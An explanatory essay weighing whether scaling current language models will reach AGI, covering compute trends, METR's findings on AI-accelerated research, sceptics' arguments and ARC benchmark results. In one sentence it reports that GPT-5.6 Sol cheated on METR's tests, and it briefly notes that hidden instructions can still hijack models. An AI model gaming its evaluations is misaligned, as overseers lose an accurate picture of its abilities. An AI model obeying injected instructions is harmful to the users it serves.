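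In the same example, extra attempts help little if nothing can tell the right answer from the 99 wrong ones. The additions have worked best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It is less clear how much they will help with decisions such as whether a company should enter a new market, since the result may take years to appear and the company can't rerun the decision.

Engineers have also made the core method much more efficient. According to studies cited by Shah and colleagues, the computation needed to match AlexNet at recognising images fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, and the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Genewein and colleagues attribute most such gains to many small improvements and only a few to breakthroughs as large as the transformer.

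Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold every year. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms make each unit about three times as effective. Multiplying these factors gives about 11, which they round down to 10. They stress that each factor is uncertain.

Recent releases are consistent with this view. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra. By OpenAI's own figures, the new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

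Newer LLMs have improved to some degree on some old problems but haven't solved them. They still make false statements with confidence, and instructions hidden in a document can still hijack them. Genewein and colleagues think these weaknesses might come from training on large collections of existing data, in which case fixing them could require major changes. Nobody knows whether the improvement will continue.

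### DeepMind's case for continuity

Shah and colleagues turn this record into an argument that the current paradigm will stay dominant for the foreseeable future. They consider two ways they could be wrong, which are that progress hits a wall or that something better replaces the paradigm. Their first three claims are meant to rule out the wall, at least until 2030, and the other three to rule out the replacement:

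1. More computation, more data and better algorithms have driven progress so far.
2. All three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for five years.
3. This growth will keep producing meaningful gains in ability.
4. The current paradigm has a large head start in money and trained people.
5. While it keeps delivering, there is less reason to invest in anything else.
6. No alternative is mature enough to show similar promise.

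The argument is weakest on AGI. Shah and colleagues call the first claim "strongly supported" but find only "reasonable support" for the third. They argue that it would be surprising if such a long record suddenly ended. That's fair, but "meaningful gains" could continue for years and still stop short of AGI.

The last three claims explain why researchers would stay with the current paradigm, perhaps even if a better one existed. The sixth claim partly follows from the fifth, because alternatives won't mature if nobody invests in them. The fifth looks weaker now than when Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025, because LeCun's and Silver's companies have since attracted a lot of money.

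In the same report, Shah and colleagues also suggest that reasoning powerful enough to reshape a model's own concepts while it works "may not arise without significant architectural innovation". Their concern is that a transformer processes all the tokens of a training text in parallel, which makes training fast but limits how much step-by-step computation the network can do. They would count a new architecture as part of the current paradigm, whereas the four-degree scale counts it as a shift. If AGI needs that kind of reasoning, they could be right that the current paradigm will continue, by their definition, even if the sceptics are right that AGI requires a shift, by the scale's.

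### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress could speed up if AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It credited about 80% of the speed-up to AI but called that number very uncertain.

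Anthropic's technical documentation for Haiku 5.5 reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't yet released. In informal polls, Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR regarded these guesses as very weak evidence.

Each employee can gain a lot from AI while the company gains only modestly. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, the work as a whole goes only about twice as fast. Researchers also still have to wait for experiments. If waiting took up half of all research time, even infinitely fast thinking could at most double the pace.

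METR's finding has other weaknesses. The benchmark index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

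Even a real doubling doesn't show that the process can sustain itself. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely does research on its own, although there were signs that this would soon change. METR (2026) had already begun testing for this change in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, with tasks such as a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

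A self-sustaining loop also requires AI to speed up research by more than the research gets harder. For example, if each new generation of models made research 1.5 times as fast, but the next generation took twice as much research to develop, progress would slow down even though the AI helped more each time. If the first generation took a year, the second would take 16 months and the third 21 months. If each generation tripled the speed instead, the second would take eight months and the third about five. We can't tell from METR's estimate which of these cases is closer to the truth.

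Research tends to get harder over time. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They don't think this will hold AI back much, because if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. But those researchers would need experiments to test their ideas and reliable ways to judge the results. An automated researcher that cheats on its tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's, could score well without making real progress.

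### Can the inputs keep growing until 2030?

Developers have increased the computation in the largest training runs by about four times a year since 2010. Shah and colleagues note that this is faster than the spread of mobile phones in the 1980s, when the number of phones doubled each year. In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether this growth could continue and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, should be possible by 2030. According to the scaling formula, that increase would cut the reducible part of the loss to about a quarter or a fifth of its previous value.

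Power doesn't look like the limit on training. Epoch expected data centres of one to five gigawatts to be possible in the United States, and developers can also split a training run between several sites. Epoch projected enough manufacturing capacity for 100 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, although with a lot of uncertainty. Signals also take time to pass through a network during training, and each adjustment of the weights has to wait for the previous one. This limits how much training fits into a few months, but Epoch didn't expect developers to reach that limit by 2030.

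Genewein and colleagues warn that even with enough chips, moving data between thousands of them, or between a chip and its memory, can take so long that much of the extra computing power is wasted.

Data is a harder constraint. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on about 800 trillion tokens, nearly 600 times as many tokens as Chinchilla was trained on. Epoch thought that new text, images, audio and video could supply enough. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious and cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

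Developers can get around a shortage of text by having models generate their own training data. Repeatedly training models on the unfiltered output of earlier models tends to make performance stall or get worse. The results are better if something filters the output, such as a proof checker that keeps only correct solutions. RL in simulated environments also produces data as fast as developers can pay for the computation. The data shortage is therefore less serious in fields with good checkers or simulators.

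Money may be the tightest limit. A run of this size would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and companies will pay that only if earlier models have been profitable enough. The potential market is enormous, since wages make up more than half of the world's economic output. By Genewein and colleagues' estimates, if investment stopped growing, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year, compared with 11 now. But Shah and colleagues note that progress in algorithms also seems to depend on investment, so the slowdown could be worse.

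### Will more computation still buy as much?

Epoch's projection is about whether developers can obtain the computation. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is less optimistic about how much that computation will improve their models. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. He estimated that RL training would need about 10,000 times more computation to match the improvement from using 100 times more computation on each answer. He concluded that RL helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning.

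RL was also cheap to expand at first because it was a small share of the total training cost. If pretraining costs $100 million and RL costs $1 million, a developer can do ten times as much RL and raise the total by only 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as high. The largest developers have roughly reached that point. Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum.

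Longer reasoning can make up some of the difference, but a developer pays for training once and for reasoning every time someone asks a question. However, Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. If prices fell tenfold each year, an answer that needed 100 times as much reasoning would cost the same in two years as a short one does today.

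Epoch and Ord could both be right. Developers might build everything Epoch thinks possible and find that it improves their models less than earlier increases did. Whether that would stop the current approach from reaching AGI depends on how much of the remaining progress has to come from computation. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that better methods can speed up progress even when computing power isn't growing any faster, which counts somewhat against Ord. METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, however, having changed its mind several times during the investigation, and those 12 months cover most of 2027, the year Ord expects the slowdown to begin.

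## What do sceptics say current systems lack?

Sceptics doubt that the current method can turn more computing power into the abilities that are still missing. According to The Decoder's summary, AAAI's panel found that today's systems struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously, lack a structured memory of past episodes, and are weak at causal reasoning and at dealing with the real world. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* quotes an interview in which Hassabis gave an overlapping list, adding reasoning and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a goal into steps and the steps into smaller steps. He also complained that the models are very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others.

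A weakness can be serious and still be easy to fix. It helps to start with how bad these ones are.

### Where GPT-5 lost its points

*A Definition of AGI* allots up to ten points to each of the ten domains. Marcus and Bengio helped write it, as did Adam Khoja, who thinks AGI could be close, so people with very different expectations accepted the same test.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
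| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The largest gain was in on-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. GPT-5 missed three points there. It lost one because it couldn't work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses, and two on induction, which means finding the rule behind a pattern.

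Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that models' trouble with induction may come from poor visual perception rather than poor reasoning. On a visual IQ test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. An engineer also found that models did much worse on ARC puzzles when he enlarged them without changing their logic, a change that would hardly affect a person's performance.

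Vision is improving too. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close this gap and those in hearing and speed.

False statements have been harder to reduce. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, which asks for very specific facts and doesn't let the model search the internet. Anthropic's models did this far less often, though still more often than people. *Challenges on the Path to AGI* (2026), a personal blog post, reports that in April 2026 the best models still scored below 60% on the test without tools or extended thinking. That score isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's figure, because a model that admits it doesn't know an answer loses accuracy without making anything up.

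Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. In this domain's tests, a system must, for example, recall the name of someone the user introduced yesterday or produce a balance sheet in the format discussed earlier in the week. Because the ten domains are weighted equally, a system with full marks in the other nine and zero in this one would still score 90%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to this weighting and asks whether anyone can call a system generally intelligent if it retains nothing between sessions. The objection is fair, and the ten separate scores are more informative than the total, since a person who couldn't form long-term memories couldn't do most jobs.

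It is also getting old. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores for only these two models. *Do we already have AGI?* predicts that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that lets it act as an agent, but that is a judgement, not a score. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast of a 50% chance that some model will score at least 95% by the end of 2028.

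Khoja and Hiscott sort the remaining work by the size of the advance it needs: ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a paradigm shift on the scale of the pretrained transformer. They think memory storage needs a standard breakthrough and everything else needs only engineering. Reasoning models were a breakthrough in size, but they count as an incremental extension under the four degrees of change, which measure how much of the system an advance replaces. Most sceptics think at least one of the gaps will take more than an advance like that.

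### Can a system learn how the world works by reading?

LeCun's main complaint is that LLMs don't have a good world model. They learn which words tend to follow which, but to plan an action a system has to predict its effects. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI similarly argues that an agent can't learn how to act by passively reading text or watching video, and that text leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers assume their readers share.

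Some evidence supports this. In IntPhys 2, a test from Meta, models watch videos and judge how physically plausible the events are. According to Khoja and Hiscott, the best models in 2025 did only slightly better than chance. Models that generate video have also struggled to make a ball bounce around a scene convincingly.

LeCun's alternative, JEPA, is short for joint embedding predictive architecture. A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including the exact position of each leaf on a tree beside the road. Most of that detail is unpredictable, and a driver doesn't need it. JEPA avoids the problem by predicting a summary:

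1. A network called an encoder turns the visible part of a video, x, into a list of numbers, E(x).
2. A second encoder turns the hidden part, y, into another list, E′(y).
3. A third network, the predictor P, uses the first list to guess the second.
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between P(E(x)) and E′(y).

Because the error is the distance between summaries, the encoders can leave out the leaves and keep the car. But they could also leave out everything. If both produced the same list for every video, the prediction would always be perfect and the system would have learned nothing. One way to prevent this is to make the second encoder a slowly changing copy of the first and not train that copy directly.

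For planning, developers also train the predictor to take a proposed action into account. The system predicts the results of many sequences of actions and picks the one that ends closest to the goal. It carries out the first action, looks at the result and plans again. Transformer reports that a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. Meta's researchers had trained the system on more than a million hours of internet video but less than 62 hours of robot recordings. So far this kind of planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's company hopes to extend it to abstract goals such as entering a new market, but there is little evidence yet about whether that will work.

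Defenders of LLMs reply that predicting text well can force a network to model whatever the text is about. In 2022 Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that internal representation, the network's predictions changed to match. Othello has only 64 squares and simple rules, though, so the experiment shows that a sequence predictor can build a world model, but not how well it could model the real world.

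Today's models also learn from images, and agents act in software environments where they see the results of what they do. Khoja and Hiscott say they would not be surprised if ordinary engineering brought large improvements on IntPhys 2. They point to MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where it is in a space. GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, still below the average person's score.

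AAAI's chapter is less pessimistic than its premise suggests. It says that having a body is sufficient for learning about causes but "not strictly necessary", and that there is no intrinsic obstacle to building embodied agents that perform at a human level.

If LeCun is right that prediction has to happen in an abstract space from the start, AGI needs the third degree of change. But a weaker version of his claim would also explain the evidence. Perhaps systems just need better world models. Developers might supply these by connecting an LLM to a simulator or training it on more video, either of which would be an extension. The gap in spatial reasoning has clearly narrowed, but the IntPhys result does not suggest similar progress in intuitive physics.

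### Do small errors ruin long tasks?

LeCun also has a mathematical argument. If every token an LLM produces has the same probability, e, of taking the answer off course, these errors are independent, and the model can never get back on course, then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n.

| Chance of error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
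| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a task of 1,000 steps would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. Better models would help, but a task ten times as long would need an error rate about ten times lower to succeed as often.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. Errors aren't independent, because one mistake can spoil the steps that depend on it. Suppose a model gets an average of ten steps wrong in a 1,000-step task, an error rate of 1%. If its mistakes come in runs of 100, there is only one run in every ten tasks on average, so about 90% of tasks contain no mistakes. Many tokens are also close to certain, and a sentence can usually continue in several acceptable ways, so departing from one particular continuation isn't necessarily an error.

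Models can also correct their own errors. Reasoning models check their steps, and coding agents run their programs and read the error messages. If a model with a 1% error rate per step corrects 95% of its errors, the effective rate falls to 0.05%, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from almost zero to 61%.

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much this has helped. GPT-4 succeeded half the time on 3.5-minute tasks. If each minute counts as one step in LeCun's formula, its effective error rate was about 18% per minute. A model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks has a rate of about 0.07%. This calculation assumes that every minute is equally risky, which can't be quite right. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, where mistakes are unusually easy to detect. Even so, the fall is far too large to fit the idea that errors inevitably overwhelm long answers.

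The argument still raises a real concern about reliability. A model can fix only the errors it notices, and some errors, such as sending money to the wrong account, can't be undone. An early mistake also stays in the text the model is working from and can lead to more mistakes. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* cites Sutskever's view in 2023 that reliability might be the hardest problem for deep learning to overcome. Transformer also reports that the best LLMs are getting better at breaking large goals into smaller ones but often fail on long, multi-step tasks.

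None of this favours a new architecture. JEPA would have the same problem if it planned far ahead, because each prediction would build on the one before. The robot gets around this by observing its surroundings again after every action, and an LLM agent can do the same. If extensions such as checking and repeated attempts keep lowering the effective error rate, overcoming compounding error doesn't require a paradigm shift.

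### Does reasoning need explicit rules?

Marcus and other supporters of neurosymbolic AI think that neural networks are good at learning patterns but bad at forming general rules. Scientific American gives the example of image generators that drew hands with six fingers because they lacked the general rule that a hand usually has five. Other researchers blame such mistakes on too little data or computing power. Newer image generators make this mistake much less often, which supports the second explanation.

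A better argument for rules is that they can greatly reduce the data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, built a system to answer questions about scenes, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. It used a neural network only to recognise the objects, and a symbolic algorithm to reason about how they were related. A pure neural network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Mao's system needed a tenth as many, and with a hundredth as many it still reached 92%. A similar system did much better than a purely neural one at guiding a robot that met unfamiliar objects while washing dishes or making tea.

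These tasks suit symbolic methods because "behind" and "green" have fairly clear meanings, but much of common sense is harder to define. In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write common sense down as logical statements, and it now contains more than 25 million of them. One statement is that people love their children. This is usually true, but a system that reasons strictly from it will draw false conclusions about the people who don't. Leslie Kaelbling, Mao's doctoral supervisor at MIT, uses symbolic methods whenever they make her robots better, but she thinks that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

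LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error. An if-then rule either applies or it doesn't, so a slight change usually has no effect, and gradient descent can't tell which way to adjust the weight. Some hybrids avoid this problem, such as logic tensor networks, which give statements a degree of truth anywhere between 0 and 1 so that slight changes affect the error.

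Sutton objects that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", because hand-built knowledge has lost to general methods so often. But the most successful hybrids don't depend much on hand-built knowledge. For AlphaGeometry, a system that solves olympiad geometry problems, DeepMind used a symbolic language to generate artificial problems and trained a neural network on them. LLMs now write and run their own programs and use the results. People designed the programming language, but they didn't have to write rules for each subject.

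The same development is also the best reply to Marcus. Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026, including a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. The proof is written in a form that the software Lean can check. In mathematics and programming, LLMs with tools already combine learning with strict logic. Marcus could reasonably call this neurosymbolic AI and say he was right about the combination, but it came from extending LLMs rather than replacing them.

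A proof checker such as Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus gave an example of a mismatch, in which GPT-3 translated a question into Cyc's logical language. The question was about touching a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation looked convincing at first, but one line implied that the date was touching the object. Today's models translate far better than GPT-3, but the risk remains because the checker doesn't test the translation. Outside mathematics, people often disagree about how to state a problem in formal terms.

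Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks current systems lack a "conductor" that could decide when to use each kind of reasoning in any field. He would consider a system with one to be AGI. An LLM that chooses when to run code is a crude conductor, and if better ones develop from it, the change is an extension. If the conductor has to be a symbolic program that uses neural networks only for perception, AGI would need the fourth degree, a departure from deep learning. Recent progress has mostly come from building on LLMs.

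### Is imitating people the wrong way to learn?

Sutton has a different objection. He argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say, while an agent needs to predict what will happen. In his view, pretraining gives a model no goal in the outside world, so nothing that happens afterwards can show that what it said was wrong.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and Silver propose agents whose experience would be one long stream rather than many short conversations. These agents would act directly on their environment, be rewarded for measurable results rather than a person's opinion of a proposed answer, and be free to reason in ways that people don't. A health assistant, for instance, could follow someone's sleep and activity for months and learn from changes in their resting heart rate, whereas a human rater reading its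 advice can judge only whether it sounds sensible.

Silver and Sutton also argue that imitation passes on human errors. A system trained to copy the reasoning of people who lived 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through spirits. To reach modern physics, it would have to make predictions, test them and give up the ideas whose predictions failed.

Sutton's preferred way of learning from experience can be written in one line. In temporal-difference learning, which he and Andrew Barto worked out in the 1980s, an agent compares each prediction with the next one:

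δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the reward the agent expects from its current situation, r is the reward it receives after acting, and V(s′) is the reward it expects from the situation it reaches. The number γ, usually just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The agent then adjusts V(s) in the direction of the error, δ. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60% and, one move later, at 50%. If γ is 1, the error is −0.1, and the program can lower its first estimate without waiting for the game to end. According to Transformer, the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm.

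Experience also helps an agent distinguish causes from correlations. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, hospital records may show that people who take it die more often, even though it helps them. An agent that only reads the records could conclude that the drug is harmful, whereas one that could assign the drug at random would find that it helps. *Challenges on the Path to AGI* makes this general point and asks whether AGI might therefore need a body. It probably doesn't need one for this purpose. A software agent can experiment by changing one line of a program and running it again, and people have learned a lot about causes by reading about other people's experiments.

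RL on LLMs answers much of Sutton's objection. When a model writes code and the developers' tests reject it, the model has a goal and a result that doesn't depend on what a person would have said. In Silver and Sutton's own example of progress, DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, human data was a useful starting point for RL rather than an obstacle. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, and RL then generated about 100 million more.

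However, this is still far from the stream of experience that Silver and Sutton describe. Developers choose the tasks, build the environments and write the tests, mainly for work where success is easy to check. Training often gives a single score to a long series of actions, so the model learns little about which actions mattered. The model also still stops learning once it is released to users.

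How big a change this calls for depends on how useful human data turns out to be. If pretrained models can learn the rest of what they need by interacting with simulations and the real world, extending current methods would close the gap, which has already narrowed a good deal since reasoning models arrived. If Sutton is right that agents should learn from experience from the start, the learning method would have to change, which is a change of the third degree.

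### Why aren't long contexts and good notes enough?

Patel, who has interviewed many of the people in this debate, thinks the main bottleneck is continual learning. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025) summarises his argument with an analogy in which a teacher sends a child into a room to try a piece on the saxophone, then sends in a different child who has only written notes on what the last one did wrong. No child would ever become a musician this way, however good the notes got. Patel says that LLMs are in the same position when he uses them to help produce his podcast, because the model starts again every session, whereas a human assistant would improve over months of feedback.

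Developers have two ways around this without changing the weights. They can put more of the past into the context (the text the model reads while it works) or let the model search stored notes. Khoja and Hiscott call the first a "contortion" that isn't practical over weeks or months. A job that generates 100,000 tokens of documents and conversation a day fills a million-token context in ten working days. Notes take up less room, but they hold only what someone has put into words. It is hard to write down the feel of a saxophone, or an experienced editor's sense of which clip will interest an audience.

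This argument has limits. LLMs do learn within a context, sometimes impressively, and an office job depends less on skills that are hard to put into words than playing an instrument does. People also rely on notes for much of what they know about their work. A system that wrote excellent notes and always found the right one might do most jobs quite well, even if it never seemed like an experienced colleague.

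Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues more basically that a system that learned by imitation can't become a continual learner just by imitating people who learn. An LLM can imitate a physics student on the first day of a degree, and it can imitate a graduate because it has read what graduates write. But if the student then spent ten years creating a field that nobody has written about, the model would have to work out everything the student had learned in order to imitate them at the end. With frozen weights, it would have to do those ten years of learning inside its context. Byrnes thinks that, realistically, the weights have to change.

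Instead of freezing the weights, developers could train the model every night on what it did that day, but new training tends to damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. Suppose one weight works best at 1 for an old task and at 3 for a new one. Training only on examples of the new task moves the weight towards 3, because those examples don't measure performance on the old task. A large network may well have a combination of weights that suits both tasks, but training on the new one alone doesn't optimise for it.

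Known remedies reduce the damage. Developers can mix old examples into the new training data, which takes more computation as the examples accumulate. They can also add a penalty for moving the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In the example, if the error on the new task is (w − 3)² and the penalty is (w − 1)², the best value for w is 2. That is halfway between the old value and the best value for the new task, so the network partly learns the new task and partly forgets the old one. The compromise can be much better in a network with billions of weights, because many of them matter for only one of the tasks.

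Newer attempts separate memory from the rest of the network. Google Research's Titans adds a small memory network whose weights keep changing while the system reads. They change more when the network predicts an item poorly, so it remembers surprising information better, and older memories gradually fade. Google's published tests were mostly about handling long texts, which is easier than learning a job. Researchers at Meta and Berkeley reported a more direct test in October 2025. They taught a model new facts and then checked how well it still answered older questions. Ordinary training cut its score by 89%. When they changed only the few memory slots most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

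That is encouraging for proponents of incremental progress, because the researchers still used gradient descent. Amodei also expects a solution close to existing ideas. In August 2025 he suggested training models to specialise in learning from their context, or updating their weights while they work. But remembering facts is easier than improving at a skill. Patel's assistant would also need to get better at judging which parts of an interview people will enjoy, with only a few vague comments as feedback, and to keep improving for years.

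Of the gaps on AAAI's list, the gap in continual learning has narrowed least in the models themselves. The blog post *Continual Learning* concludes that it is impossible to predict when AGI will arrive while this ability is missing. Khoja and Hiscott call it the most uncertain gap but think one breakthrough, as large as the one that produced reasoning models, would probably close it. They may be right, but they are guessing the size of a discovery that nobody has made yet. The sceptics will be right only if the solution turns out to be a new learning rule rather than just nightly training with a well-designed memory.

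### How much less data do people need?

People can learn a lot from little experience. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* cites learning to drive in a few dozen hours, solving an ARC puzzle from a couple of examples and adjusting to a new job. Researchers call this sample efficiency, although the essay suggests that the term may cover a mix of different abilities. If so, a system could catch up with people on one of them and remain far behind on another.

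The size of the gap depends heavily on the comparison. Florida requires learner drivers to complete 50 hours of supervised driving, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on the road, over 130,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because Waymo's cars could drive well long before they reached that total and the company needs them to be safer than a teenager who has just passed the test.

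Language gives a cleaner comparison. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by early adolescence, according to an estimate from BabyLM, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is about 10,000 times as many. But Chinchilla also learned far more facts than any child knows, and children also learn by seeing, hearing and handling things.

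A common reply is that the child didn't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and perhaps that was the human equivalent of pretraining. On this view, a person learning something new should be compared with an LLM that has already been pretrained. LLMs look much better by that standard, because they can often pick up a new task from a few examples in their context. There is also some direct evidence of inherited knowledge. Transformer mentions that babies only minutes old prefer to look at shapes arranged like a face.

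But the genome is too small to hold much pretraining of the kind LLMs get. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values and so two bits of information. That makes about 750 megabytes, and only part of it relates to the brain. Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 200 times as much. Evolution must therefore have mostly passed on a plan for building the brain, some basic drives and a way of learning, not a detailed store of learned connections.

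People also learn quickly in areas where evolution can't have prepared them directly, such as driving and algebra. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* suggests that evolution optimised people for sample-efficient learning itself. If so, the comparison with evolution supports the sceptics more than their opponents, because evolution's main contribution would have been a better learning method, which is what Sutskever and Sutton say is missing. Engineers wouldn't necessarily have to copy the brain's method, though. Pretraining could itself teach a network to learn efficiently, and LLMs' ability to pick up tasks from a few examples is a sign that it already does to some extent.

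Inefficiency may also matter less for machines. Every human driver learns separately, but a company can train one model and copy it a million times, so it can afford to spend far more on training. This works when many people need the same skill and there is plenty of data, or a simulator to produce it. It doesn't help with a rare disease that has affected 40 people, or with the habits of one particular office, where there is little data and the model has to learn on the job.

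## How have the predictions of each side fared?

Sceptics have turned several of these gaps into tests that they expected LLMs to fail, and proponents of incremental progress have predicted dates for AGI and the steps towards it. LLMs passed most of the tests sooner than the sceptics expected. The earliest dates predicted for AGI also passed without a system that most researchers would call AGI.

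### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, date from 2019. Each one usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, loose shapes might fall to the bottom, or everything except the largest shape might vanish. The solver then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and draw the result. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. Solving them takes only basic concepts that children have by about the age of four.

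For years LLMs did very badly on this benchmark. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although a brute-force search through simple programs could have reached 49% as early as 2020. Chollet and Knoop launched a $1 million prize in June 2024 in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, whose full title includes the claim that LLMs won't lead to AGI. That December, they still considered the benchmark far from beaten.

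Later the same month, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With 1,024 samples per puzzle instead of six, it scored 87.5%, at an estimated cost of $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had trained this version on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't tested one without that training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

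In the same article, Chollet predicted that a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, might cut o3's score to under 30%. He was right, as the cheaper configuration of o3 got only 4% in partial testing, according to the forum post *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*. But by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90% on both versions, as Alberto Romero wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

Part of the rise comes from longer reasoning and from harnesses, the software that runs a model during a test. One harness made Gemini 3 Pro propose solutions, check them and try again. This raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

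Practice may account for another part. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the reasoning behind the solutions that pass a check. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says it believes something like this has happened, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence is that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' own colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, but not that Google trained it to pass the test.

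### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most a few keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out what the objects do, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to achieve it.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

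level score = (h/a)²

Here h is the number of actions a fairly efficient person needed, and a is the number the AI took. The score has a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

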